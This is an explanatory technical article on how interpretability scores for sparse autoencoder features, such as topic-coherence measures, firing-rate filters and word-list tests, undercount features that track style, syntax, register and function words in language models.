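# Interpretability metrics and the features they undercount: style, syntax and function words

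## What interpretability scores measure, and what function words are

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a language model is computing from the numbers inside it. They often break those numbers down into *features* (also called latents), which are directions or units in the model's internal activity that are active on some inputs and not others. One model can yield millions of features, too many for anyone to read, so researchers use scores to estimate how many make sense to a person. Many of these scores rise when the words or texts that go with a feature are similar in spelling, meaning or subject. This similarity can be called *lexical-topical coherence*.

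*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes a feature in Google's Gemma-2-9B model that does well by this standard. It pushes the model toward the words "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled", "coldest" and "frozen", so it is easy to name. A feature that stays active throughout formal prose, whether the text is a lease, a journal abstract or a bank's reply to a complaint, would be harder to name, because these texts have no subject in common and no single word sets the feature off. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) documents a feature close to this. When the researchers weakened it, the model wrote casually ("This is super important because"), and when they strengthened it, the prose turned highly academic. Changing a feature's strength to see what happens to the output is called *steering*.

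If both features are real, an evaluation that accepts the refrigeration feature but rejects the formality feature gives a skewed picture of what the model represents. Some scores have the opposite fault and are too high for a feature that fires only on one common word.

### From text to labelled features

A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called the token's *activations*. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to many neurons responding to several unrelated things, because a model probably represents more features than it has neurons.

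A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo the crowding. It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, its *dictionary*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their encoder turns an activation vector **x** into one number per feature:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

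Each feature *i* has its own row of encoder weights. The dot product measures how far **x** points along that row, the constant *b* shifts the result, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The full list of these numbers is the *sparse code*, and nearly all its entries are zero. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the original vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

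Here *F* is the number of features in the dictionary, **c** is a constant vector, and each **d** is the decoder vector of one feature, the direction that feature adds when active. Training reduces both the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors and a penalty on total feature activity, which keeps the code sparse. The largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active per token.

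Neither quantity measures subject matter. Training favors features that help reconstruct activations while keeping few features active, and the activations on "the" need reconstructing as much as those on "freezer". *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that an SAE that reconstructs one token's state at a time gains from capturing surface details alongside semantic content. To correct this, it proposes training on longer spans. A dictionary should therefore contain many features that have little to do with topic. The preference for topic enters later, when people label and score the features.

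A new feature has an index but no name. To label feature 31164353 in the 34-million-feature dictionary, Templeton and colleagues ran a large body of text through the model and looked at the passages that activated the feature most strongly. Essentially all of them referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. Because there are thousands of features to label, researchers have a language model read the top passages for each one and write a short explanation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object that this assumes an interpretable feature must have a meaning that can be stated briefly. They propose a weaker requirement, that a person should be able to grasp the feature intuitively and so tell passages that activate it from passages that do not.

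The formality feature shows how a label can miss what a feature does. Its description from activating text is "second-person recommendations", of the legal or medical kind ("You should"), while its description from steering concerns formality and academic tone. Someone who saw only the first description would probably classify the feature as one for advice. Similarly, a feature for formal prose could get a topical label if its twenty strongest passages all came from court rulings.

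A second way to label a feature is to list the vocabulary words whose vectors align best with its decoder direction, instead of using the passages. The refrigeration words come from such a list. Shu and colleagues warn that these lists can mislead when they include frequent words, because those words often have unusually long vectors. One proposed correction lowers the score of any word that responds to many features. This is reasonable if the aim is a specific label, but it is most likely to lower the scores of function words.

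### Features of form

A *function word* has a mainly grammatical role. In "The committee has rejected the proposal", "the" and "has" are function words, while "committee", "rejected" and "proposal" are content words. English has a few hundred function words, including articles, pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. They make up a large share of most text but give little information about its subject.

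*Syntax* is the arrangement of words into phrases and sentences. "The dog chased the cat" and "It was the cat that the dog chased" describe the same event with different structures. *Register* is the variety of language suited to a situation. "Kids can't come in" and "Children are not permitted to enter" state the same rule in different registers. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) separates register from vocabulary by using words with both a slang and a literal sense, such as English "sick", which can mean excellent or ill. It records which features are active at that word alone. Since the word stays the same, its spelling cannot explain a difference in features. *Framing* is how a speaker presents a statement. "The bridge is unsafe", "I suspect the bridge is unsafe" and "In the film, the bridge is unsafe" share a topic, but the first asserts the danger as fact, the second expresses a suspicion,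 and the third describes fiction.

A feature that tracks any of these is a *feature of form*. There are two kinds, and most of the confusion about undercounting starts when people group them together.

A *single-word detector* fires on one word or mark. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) cites one from a public dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, labelled 'the phrase "The" at the start of sentences'. A *distributed style feature* tracks a manner spread over a passage, with no trigger word. A judge sees the same word highlighted in every top passage for a single-word detector, which makes the feature easy to label. Its word list is consistent too. Liu and Deng show a feature whose list consists of "your", "Your", "yours" and equivalents in Thai, Lithuanian and Korean, and it passes the same three tests as the refrigeration feature. For a distributed style feature,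 the judge sees a handful of passages about different things, with scattered highlighting. Scores can therefore be too high for single-word detectors and too low for distributed style features, and an average over all features of form would hide both errors.

Researchers also use the word "semantic" to mean different things. Bhalla and colleagues divide the influences on a token into global ones, which hold steady across neighbouring tokens, and local ones, which come and go. They call features of the first kind semantic and features of the second kind syntactic. In a sentence explaining photosynthesis, they expect "discussion of plant biology" or "scientific explanation" to stay active throughout and "plural noun" to be active only at words like "plants". But formality also holds steady, and "scientific explanation" sounds more like a register than a subject. For Liu and Deng, a feature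 is semantic when the tokens that activate it, or that it promotes, form a coherent cluster. A feature for formal prose would probably be semantic in the first sense but not the second, while a feature for "your" would probably be semantic only in the second.

### How topic models shaped the scores

The habit of equating interpretability with a common subject predates SAEs and goes back to *topic models*, which are statistical methods for sorting large collections of documents. The standard one, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over the vocabulary. Users normally see a topic as a list of its ten or so most probable words. Only some of these lists make obvious sense, and around 2009 researchers began to measure how much sense they made.

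For *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence* (2010), Newman, Lau and colleagues asked nine people to rate 237 topics from news articles and books on a scale from 1 (useless) to 3 (useful). The guidelines favoured coherent, easily labelled, "subject-heading-like" topics and suggested imagining the topic in a search interface. All nine people gave a 3 to "space earth moon science scientist light nasa mission planet mars" and a 1 to both "soon short longer carried rest turned raised filled turn allowed" and "act sense adv person ppr plant sax genus applied dis".

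That last list reads like abbreviations from an old dictionary, with "adv." for adverb, "ppr." for present participle and "Sax." for Saxon. It is useless as a search category but might be excellent at detecting dictionary entries. Newman and colleagues described their low-scoring topics as "stable and robust statistical features" of the data. *Evaluating Topic Quality with Posterior Variability* (2019) contains a similar pair from the *New York Times*. People gave 3.4 to a topic of banks, debt, loans and investors, and 1.0 to "world, one, like, good, even, know, think, get, many, got", which could well be the vocabulary of opinion columns or quoted speech.

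Newman and colleagues also wanted a formula to stand in for the raters. The most consistent one was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w_i, w_j) = \log \frac{p(w_i, w_j)}{p(w_i)\,p(w_j)}$$

They estimated the probabilities from ten-word windows in Wikipedia and took the mean or median score over all 45 pairs of a topic's top ten words. On the news topics, the median score correlated with human ratings at 0.78, about as well as the raters agreed with one another (0.79).

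PMI has an upper limit that matters for function words. Two words cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs at all, so their PMI can never exceed −log of the more common word's probability. If a word appears in half of all windows, its PMI with any other word is at most log 2, about 0.7. Two words that each appear in one window out of ten thousand can reach log 10,000, about 9.2. A list of very common words is therefore bound to score low, even if a grammarian would immediately recognise how the words are related.

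*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the other influential measure, the *word-intrusion test*. People see a topic's five most probable words shuffled with an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another, and try to pick the odd one out. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", almost everyone picks "apple". A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder.

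This format allows words to be grouped by form. Someone shown "whereby", "hence", "thereof", "upon", "shall" and "guitar" would easily pick "guitar" as the odd one out. Chang and colleagues ruled out such groupings by instructing their judges to attend to what words mean and to disregard syntactic usage and spelling. Before fitting any model, they also deleted the *stop words*, a standard list of very common words made up largely of function words.

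Removing stop words made sense for their purpose. Someone exploring twenty years of newspaper articles wants to find subjects, and if the stop words stay in, "the" and "of" tend to fill the top of every list. But these words are the main evidence in stylometry, the statistical study of authorship and style, because writers use them at characteristic rates whatever they are writing about.

### The same habits in topic models built from SAEs

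*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) defines a topic model for embeddings (vectors that represent whole documents) and shows that, under certain assumptions, fitting it amounts to training an SAE. The paper concludes that SAE features are best understood as thematic components. But the mathematics also allows stylistic components. It requires each document vector to be a sum of directions with non-negative strengths, and a direction for formality would satisfy that as well as one for refrigeration. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that document embeddings also carry sentiment, length and style, which their model may encode alongside themes.

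Their text processing strongly favors themes, though. They filter out stop words and reduce every remaining word to its dictionary form, which also removes tense and number. When they learn which words go with which feature, a background distribution absorbs words that are common everywhere, and each word counts in proportion to log(*N*/*df*), where *N* is the number of documents and *df* the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every document therefore gets a weight of log 1, which is zero. The evaluation reuses both older measures, a relatedness rating and an intruder test, with a language model as the judge.

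Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, build topics out of SAE features instead of words. They represent each document by how often each feature fires strongly in it, and describe a topic by the labels of its top features. They claim that features can capture "style, tone, and discourse patterns", which word lists miss. Yet before fitting their models, they discard every feature whose label concerns programming, mathematics, grammar, text formatting or stop words. They also discard every feature that is active on more than 1% of the SAE's training data or appears in more than 90% of the documents. About 8,750 of the roughly 16,000 features remain. They call this step crucial and report that without it their models do poorly on their benchmarks, which include coherence ratings and intrusion. In the rating prompt, they suggest that the judge consider what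 a group of features is "about".

Some style features pass this filter. The label "instances of humor or comedic elements in the text" gets through, for example, and Zheng and colleagues think that some of their new topics reflect argumentative style. But the label rule targets single-word detectors, such as those for "the" or "of". The 1% rule could also remove a broad formality feature, even one with a good label, because so much text is formal.

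### Three ways a feature can go missing

A feature of form can drop out of an evaluation at three different points, and the remedy depends on which.

*Exclusion by definition* happens when the criterion for a good feature is itself a kind of lexical-topical coherence. Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings and its effect is concentrated on few tokens. A feature that slightly shifts thousands of words toward a formal register fails this test, and a better judge or larger sample would not change that. Liu and Deng still study what the other features contribute to the model's computation, but a reader could wrongly take "non-semantic" to mean "uninterpretable".

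A feature is *scored low* when it fits the definition but the measurement handles it badly. Paulo and Belrose adapted the intruder test to SAE features by showing whole passages, and they describe such a weakness in another of their methods, which needs less compute. It uses a small embedding model to check whether the passages that activate a feature are close together. The embedding reflects the passage as a whole and barely depends on which token the feature fired on, so the passages for a "your" feature could look unrelated.

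A feature is *discarded before scoring* when a filter removes it because of its label or firing rate, as in the pipeline of Zheng and colleagues. This loss is the hardest to notice because the final report contains no low score for the feature.

In all three cases the quantity of interest is the *undercount*:

$$\text{undercount} = \frac{\text{topical features accepted}}{\text{real topical features}} - \frac{\text{features of form accepted}}{\text{real features of form}}$$

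Suppose a metric accepts 160 of 200 real topical features and 20 of 50 real features of form. The undercount is 80% minus 40%, or 40 percentage points. A negative value would mean that the metric accepts features of form at a higher rate than topical ones, which could happen if most of the 50 were single-word detectors. The denominators have to include every real feature in the dictionary, because a count made after the filter would omit some of the features in dispute.

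## Listing the features of form before any filter is applied

Measuring an undercount starts with a list of the features of form in a dictionary. Researchers have mostly built such lists piecemeal, by taking a distinction that linguists or critics already recognise, such as noun versus verb or slang versus literal use, and searching for features that respond to it. These searches cover different models and layers, so their counts do not add up to a total for any one dictionary, but they indicate which kinds of feature to look for and how to look for them.

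### Parts of speech

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for features that track grammatical classes such as noun, verb and determiner. They used a collection of about 250,000 English words and punctuation marks, each tagged with one of 17 classes. They ran it through Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and applied a public SAE with 131,072 features at layer 30, close to the model's output. For each class, they trained a classifier to separate its words from all others, with a penalty that pushes most features' weights to zero. They then ranked the features that counted in favor of the class and selected them from the top down until 95% of the class's words activated at least one selected feature.

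The lists for all 17 classes together contain only 498 features. A classifier restricted to these 498 chose the right class for about 88% of words, roughly the same as a classifier using every feature. Accuracy fell to 69% when the researchers replaced half of the 498 with random features, and to 24% when they replaced all of them.

Few of these features are specific to one class, though. On new text, a class's group of features nearly always fired on the class's own words, but the other groups often fired on them too. On average, the right group accounted for 27% of the firing across all 17 groups, compared with 100% for perfect selectivity and 6% for none. A search of the dictionary for a single noun feature might therefore find nothing convincing, even though the dictionary as a whole separates nouns from other words quite well. The inventory should list a group of features for each part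 of speech.

Determiners, conjunctions and other classes with few members needed smaller groups of features than nouns and verbs. Bondielli and colleagues caution that this may not reflect an abstract category, because a handful of single-word detectors for "the", "a" and "this" would cover most determiners. In a control that gave each word form a random class, the classifier reached only 54%, so it does more than memorise words. But a classifier that used the model's input embeddings, which depend on the word and not on its sentence, also reached 88%. Most of the accuracy could therefore come from each word's usual class, and some of the 498 features are probably closer to single-word detectors than to features for sentence structure.

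### Register

*A Universal Vibe?* looked for features of informal register in Gemma-2-9B-IT, using English, Hebrew and Russian words that have both a slang and a literal meaning. In each language, the researchers kept the 100 features whose firing rate rose most from literal to slang uses. Nine features appeared in all three lists at layer 9, and ten did at layer 20. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the lists shared an average of 0.74 features and never more than seven. Steering with the average direction of the ten layer-20 features also made the model's writing less formal in all nine languages tested, six of which, including Japanese and Amharic, were not used in the search. In those six, the average formality score fell from 0.55 with the strongest steering toward formal language to 0.25 with the strongest steering toward informal language. A language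 model assigned the scores, and its ratings correlated moderately (0.62) with human ones.

No single feature detected most slang without also firing often on literal uses. When feature 93521 at layer 20 fired, the use was slang 97% of the time, but it fired on only 24% of slang tokens. Feature 26379 fired on more than 85% of them, but also often on literal uses. Only about half of the shared features had word lists that looked informal ("dudes", "vibes", "swag", "dope"), and the rest had no obvious pattern. A score based on word lists would therefore probably exclude about half of this set. It is less certain whether that would be a mistake, because the main steering test used the average of all ten features and so does not show whether each one contributes. Slang and literal uses of a word also differ in more than register (the slang "sick" is praise, for instance), so some of these features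 may respond to attitude.

Features for broader styles turned up in a search for language-specific features. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, studied 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B. They kept features that fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language, if no other language reached half of the highest rate. Of about two million features, 540 qualified. Two of the English ones, both at layer 15, seem to track style. The label for feature 67343 covers "conversational and narrative fragments", fillers and hesitations, and the label for feature 5889 covers formal or factual writing, including its dates, conjunctions, prepositions and punctuation.

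The evidence for these two features is weaker than for the slang features, because it consists only of labels and example passages. The transcribed chat in the examples, full of "yeah" and "uh", differs from the sentences from government reports in subject as well as style. Both features belong in the inventory as candidates until someone tests them on casual and formal texts about the same subject.

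### Literary technique and voice

Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, searched for techniques that writing courses teach. They wrote 60 scene prompts and had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B narrate each one in three ways: freely, without clichés, and under the rule "show, don't tell" (conveying emotion through bodily reactions and sensory detail without naming it). In each model, one feature stood out under the third instruction: feature 32213 at layer 15 of Llama and feature 15097 at layer 20 of Gemma. With the Gemma feature strengthened, a scene of a couple breaking up over dinner opened with clinking silverware, a hissing steamer and murmurs from other tables. The unsteered version was already fairly sensory, with candlelight and a white tablecloth, so in this example steering changed the degree of sensory detail.

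The same study describes eleven features in each model connected with first-person voice. Strengthening one of them makes the model speak more like an institutional assistant ("I am a language model"). Llama's show-don't-tell feature is also among the eleven. When the model is steered with it and asked about its inner experience, it produces lines about its body as a story. A feature can therefore need two entries in the inventory, and a label based on one kind of prompt would miss the second.

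Presa and de Oliveira also tested two techniques, using twelve pairs of passages with matching content for each. They found a feature in Llama for defamiliarization, which is describing familiar things as if they were strange. They did not find one for *free indirect discourse*, in which the narration takes on a character's thoughts without a phrase like "she thought" ("She looked at the clock. Late again, of course."). Their candidate features tended toward defamiliarization instead. They suggest that free indirect discourse depends on sentence fragments and the absence of verbs such as "thought" and "noticed", so finding it may require looking at patterns across many features. Twelve pairs may also have been too few. In either case, the model could represent the technique without having one feature for it.

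A different kind of SAE may help find styles that extend over a passage. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes one that learns features from activations averaged over a whole message in a conversation. Part of the motivation was that many ordinary SAE features are "boring", because they concern syntax or particular tokens and seem irrelevant to safety, an assumption the note does not test. In trials on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language-model judge preferred the averaged features 77% of the time as a full description of a message. But they were worse for picking out one message among ten (74%, against 95% for ordinary features), because ordinary features often record specific phrases. Averaging could therefore bring out a distributed style feature while hiding single-word detectors, so a thorough inventory would use both kinds of SAE.

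### Dense latents

A feature for formal English is likely to be active on a large share of tokens. Researchers call such a feature a *dense latent*, usually when it is active on more than 10% of all tokens. Dense latents are hard to interpret from the passages that activate them, so some researchers suspected they were by-products of SAE training.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) took the directions covered by an SAE's dense latents and erased them from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B. They then trained a new SAE on what remained, and it learned very few dense latents. Erasing the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents did not produce this drop. Density therefore seems to originate in the model's own activations.

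Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, three of which concern form. *Position latents* vary with the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. To qualify, a latent's activity needed a rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4. Extra line breaks did not affect the latents that follow paragraphs, so these seem to track real paragraph boundaries. *Meaningful-word latents*, mostly in early layers, separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from everything else. Whether a token belongs to one of those four word classes predicts the firing of many of these latents with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one pair, the first latent fires on words heavy in meaning and the second on proper nouns and words like "the", "in" and "a". *Alphabet latents* raise or lower the probability of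 many possible next tokens with the same first letter. Sun and colleagues found 114 of these at layer 25, and the 21 that were dense made up a fifth of all the dense latents in that layer.

*Context-binding latents* track subject matter, but the subject changes from text to text. One pair switched between facts about casinos and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Steering with a latent from this pair moved the model's continuation toward the idea that latent had tracked in that text. A judge found the result unclear 4% of the time when given examples from the same text, and 71% of the time when given examples from other texts. A labeller who pooled passages from many texts would probably call such a latent uninterpretable.

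The last two classes have no clear connection to form or topic. *Nullspace latents* lie largely in directions that barely affect which token the model predicts, although one pair strongly affects how uncertain the prediction is. *PCA latents* follow the direction along which the activations vary most.

A density filter therefore removes both features of form and other latents, so the inventory cannot count every dense latent as a feature of form. The six classes also cover less than half of the dense latents, and some of the rest may be noise. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports an extreme case, an SAE for the research model Pythia in which about 10% of all features fire more than 90% of the time. The paper calls such cases pathological.

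Most dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, one for each end of a single scale, so a pair should usually count as one feature. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the study by Sun and colleagues, reports that retraining an SAE from a different random start yields the same overall set of dense directions but different individual latents. A list of dense latents by index number is therefore valid for only one SAE.

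### What a limit on firing rate removes

Suppose a sample of 100,000 tokens includes 40,000 from formal documents, and a formality feature fires on half of those 40,000 and nowhere else. The table uses invented numbers to compare this feature with three others under the two limits mentioned so far, 10% and the 1% that Zheng and colleagues used for their topic models.

| Feature | Tokens it fires on | Firing rate | 10% limit | 1% limit |
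|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | 20 | 0.02% | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| "The" at the start of a sentence | 600 | 0.6% | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| "The" anywhere | 5,000 | 5% | Keeps it | Removes it |
| Formality | 20,000 | 20% | Removes it | Removes it |

The formality feature fails both limits however well it tracks formality. Its rate also depends on the sample. If only 10,000 of the tokens came from formal documents, it would fire on 5% of all tokens and stay under the 10% limit. Andrylie and colleagues required a rate above 10% within one language, so a feature that fires on 30% of English tokens qualifies. In an even mixture of 15 languages, that feature could fire on only 2% of tokens overall. Anyone who applies a limit on firing rate should therefore state what text they measured the rate on.

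Training can also act as a filter. An SAE's usual sparsity penalty depends on the average firing rate, so it makes no difference whether one feature fires constantly or many fire occasionally. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, added a term that grows with the square of each feature's rate. If *p* is a feature's firing rate and *p*₀ the rate at which the extra term catches up with the ordinary one, the new penalty has the form

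$$\sum_i \left( p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0} \right)$$

With *p*₀ at 10%, one feature that fires on half of all tokens incurs a penalty of 0.5 + 2.5 = 3. Ten features that each fire on 5% of tokens incur a total penalty of 0.75, although the ordinary penalty is the same in both cases. The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. But Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was desirable. Some dense latents might be meaningful directions that nobody has yet interpreted, and the penalty might just split a dense latent into several rarer and equally obscure ones. An evaluator who receives such an SAE would see no sign of the features that the penalty had kept from forming.

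They also recommend weighting each feature's interpretability score by how often it fires, since a frequent feature that nobody understands affects more of the model's activity than a rare one. This is sensible when the scores are accurate, but if distributed style features are scored too low, the weighting magnifies the error. In the example above, the formality feature would count a thousand times as much as the refrigeration feature, and a developer could raise the SAE's average score by removing it.

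Minimum firing rates can also remove features of form. For one analysis, *A Universal Vibe?* required features to fire on at least 5% of slang tokens, which left 892 features at layer 9 and 169 at layer 20. The researchers applied this rule only after choosing the top 100 features in each language, because applying it earlier could have changed which features the three languages shared.

Shortening passages may also exclude style features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) kept a feature only if it had at least 15 activating passages in two million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of them after the researchers shortened them. These rules excluded 35% of features on average in smaller dictionaries, and between 51% and 79% in a set of larger ones for Gemma. The researchers acknowledge that this may favor simpler features. A detector for "the" needs only one word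 of text, but a formality feature that builds up over several sentences could easily stop firing when most of the passage is cut.

### Topical features that fire on function words

A feature that fires on "the" is often not a feature of form, because a model may use the position of a function word to store information about the subject.

Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, measured which features function tokens activate in Gemma2-9B. They defined function tokens as the 122 most common tokens, which make up 40% of ordinary text and include punctuation and line breaks. They ran about five million tokens through the model and recorded which of roughly a million features each token activated at least once. At layer 20, the full stop alone activated 51% of the features, and the ten most common tokens together activated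 76%.

Frequency explains part of this result, because a single activation was enough to link a token to a feature and the full stop is very common. But its frequency was the same at every layer, and its share was only 23% at layer 9, so something else must account for the rise to 51%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that function tokens activate the features from earlier in the text that best predict what comes next. They asked the model, in English, to name the capital of Russia in Chinese. Features for speaking Chinese and for Russia fired on the words "Chinese" and "Russia" and again on later function tokens. To test whether such later activations can affect the answer, they asked where Mount Fuji is and changed the activations only at the prompt's final line break. Adding the Russia feature there changed the answer from "Japan" to "Russia". When they asked for the name of a university, adding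 the feature could produce "Moscow State University", which suggests that it makes the answer about Russia rather than just inserting the country's name.

They attribute this to training, because content words are hardest to predict straight after a function word. In an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained from scratch, the average error (cross-entropy loss) was 4.27 for these cases, 3.08 for a content word after another content word, and below 2 for function words. After "the capital of", almost any place name is grammatical, so the model has to use the wider context. Training would therefore push the model strongly to gather topical information at function words. The case studies involve only a few hand-picked features, but the Mount Fuji test shows that topical information at a line break can change the answer.

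The tokens a feature fires on are therefore a poor guide to whether it represents form or topic. If an evaluator counts every feature that fires on "the" as a feature of form, the list will include features for Russia and the United Kingdom. A filter that removes every feature whose strongest tokens are stop words may discard topical features as well. An evaluator can better check a feature by changing the subject, for example from "Russia" to "the UK", while keeping the function word and sentence structure the same. If the feature's activity at the later function words changes, it probably carries information about the subject. The evaluator can also do the reverse, keeping the subject and changing the way the sentence is written.

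The table below brings these types together. Where the studies give no firing rate, the second column says so.

| Type of feature | How often it fires | Where it fires | How to find it | Which filter would lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word detector | At most as often as its word | On one word or mark | Read the top passages or the word list | A stop-word or grammar-label filter; a 1% limit if the word is common |
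| Part-of-speech group | At least one member fires on about 95% of the class | On words of one class, with much overlap | Train a sparse classifier on tagged text | A grammar-label filter; any test that expects one feature per class |
| Position latent | On more than 10% of tokens | At changing strength through a sentence, paragraph or text | Correlate its activity with distance from the start | A 10% limit |
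| Meaningful-word latent | On more than 10% of tokens | On content words, or on the remaining words, mostly in early layers | Predict its firing from word class | A 10% limit |
| Alphabet latent | On more than 10% of tokens for 21 of 114 at one layer | Before a wide range of words, near the model's output | List the next tokens that it makes more or less likely | A 10% limit, for the dense ones |
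| Informal register | On anything from a quarter to over 85% of slang tokens, in two examples | On slang uses of a word | Compare slang and literal uses of the same word | A minimum firing rate; a test for coherent word lists |
| Conversational or formal style | On more than 10% of tokens in its language | Across much of a passage | Compare firing rates between kinds of text, then match the topics | A 10% limit; a test on shortened passages |
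| Literary technique | No rate given | Across a scene | Compare two versions of one scene, then steer | A search limited to the commonest features; for free indirect discourse, any search for a single feature |
| Topical feature on function words (not a feature of form) | No rate given | On the topic word and on later function words | Change the subject and keep the function words | A filter that removes features by the token they fire on |

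## Checking scores based on word similarity or on a definition of meaning

An evaluator can often work out which features of form a scoring rule will reject before computing any scores, usually by reading the formula, the cutoffs and the instructions to any judge. It helps to take a few features of known type, such as a detector for "your", a feature for formal prose and a feature for refrigeration, and check what each would need to pass. The result sometimes differs from what the score's name suggests.

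### Three tests on a list of words

Liu and Deng classify features from the model's weights, without running any text through the model. For each feature, they use the decoder vector to list the tokens the feature makes more likely (the output list) and the encoder weights to list the tokens most likely to activate it (the input list). They compared 23 ways of scoring such lists and kept three that correlated only moderately with one another. A feature counts as semantic if it passes all three.

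*Edit-distance similarity* measures how alike two tokens *s* and *t* are in spelling:

$$\text{similarity}(s, t) = 1 - \frac{d(s, t)}{\max(|s|, |t|)}$$

Here *d* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one token into the other, and |*s*| is the length of *s*. The feature's score is the average over all 45 pairs of its top ten tokens.

*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two tokens' embeddings, the fixed vectors that the model stores for them. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The score is again the average similarity over the 45 pairs.

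*Entropy* measures how evenly a feature's effect falls on its top 100 tokens. A standard formula (softmax) converts the tokens' scores into shares *p* that add up to 1, and the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \log p_i$$

It is 0 if one token has the whole share and log 100, about 4.605, if all 100 have equal shares. Low entropy passes.

None of the three measures has a natural cutoff, so Liu and Deng used the median. For output lists, they took the median from a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model, so half of that layer's features pass each test. The table gives the cutoffs for Gemma-2-9B and the scores of three features that pass.

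| Test | Cutoff | Refrigeration | "your" | "ex" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit-distance similarity | At least 0.195 | 0.315 | 0.358 | 0.330 |
| Cosine similarity | At least 0.332 | 0.424 | 0.360 | 0.480 |
| Entropy | At most 0.550 | 0.084 | 0.001 | 0.463 |

The "your" feature does better than the refrigeration feature on two of the three tests, so this rule does not exclude function words as such. The "ex" list also passes, although its entries ("Ex", "EX", "exh", "exc" and similar fragments) share letters more clearly than a meaning.

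A few edit distances worked by hand show why. Similarity here is 1 minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer word. "Your" and "your" are one edit apart (0.75), "your" and "yours" are one edit apart (0.80), and "Your" and "yours" are two edits apart (0.60), so the three words average 0.72. Among "however", "thus" and "moreover", only "however" and "moreover" have any similarity (three edits, 0.625), so the average is 0.21. The words "ice" and "cold" are four edits apart, so their similarity is 0.

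An average of 0.21 would narrowly pass in both Gemma models, where the cutoffs are 0.157 and 0.195, but only because two of the connectives end alike. "But", "hence" and "also" average 0, and so do "ice", "cold" and "snow". The test separates spelling variants from different words, whether those words are grammatical or topical. The refrigeration list passes because it includes "freezer", "Freezer" and "freezing"; "cold" and "coldest"; and "refrigeration" and "refrigerated".

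The entropy test is the most likely to exclude distributed style features. If a feature affects *n* tokens equally and nothing else, its entropy is log *n*. The Gemma-2-9B cutoff of 0.55 corresponds to an *n* of about 1.7, so a feature must concentrate on roughly one or two tokens to pass. A formality feature that favored twenty formal words equally would have an entropy of about 3.0, so it would fail even the looser Llama-3.1-8B cutoff of 2.91.

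The input lists have very different cutoffs. For the two Gemma models, their entropy cutoff is between 4.604 and 4.605, almost the maximum. A feature can therefore pass while responding nearly equally to 100 tokens, which is not the "spiky" distribution that Liu and Deng describe. The cosine cutoff for Llama's input lists is only 0.028. *LLaCO* (2026) reports average cosines between 0.016 and 0.030 for pairs of tokens in eight language models, one of them the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. Half the features in Llama's calibration layer thus have input lists whose tokens are about as similar as random tokens, or less similar. Because the cutoff is the median, half the features pass however weak the property is in that layer.

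### What the pass rates, the judge and the ablations establish

Averaged over all layers, 24.01% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.62% in Gemma-2-9B pass the three tests on their output lists when the cutoffs are set at the median. Moving the cutoffs to the 25th percentile raises the share to about 50% in each model, and moving them to the 75th lowers it to about 10%. The pattern across layers barely changes, so the method is better suited to comparing layers than to counting interpretable features.

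The result also depends on whether the input or output list is scored. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the early layers pass on their output lists, but many pass on their input lists. The pattern reverses near the end of the model, and more than half of the features in the final layer pass on their output lists. An evaluator who scored only the output lists in an early layer would reject nearly every single-word detector there, including those that clearly recognise their word.

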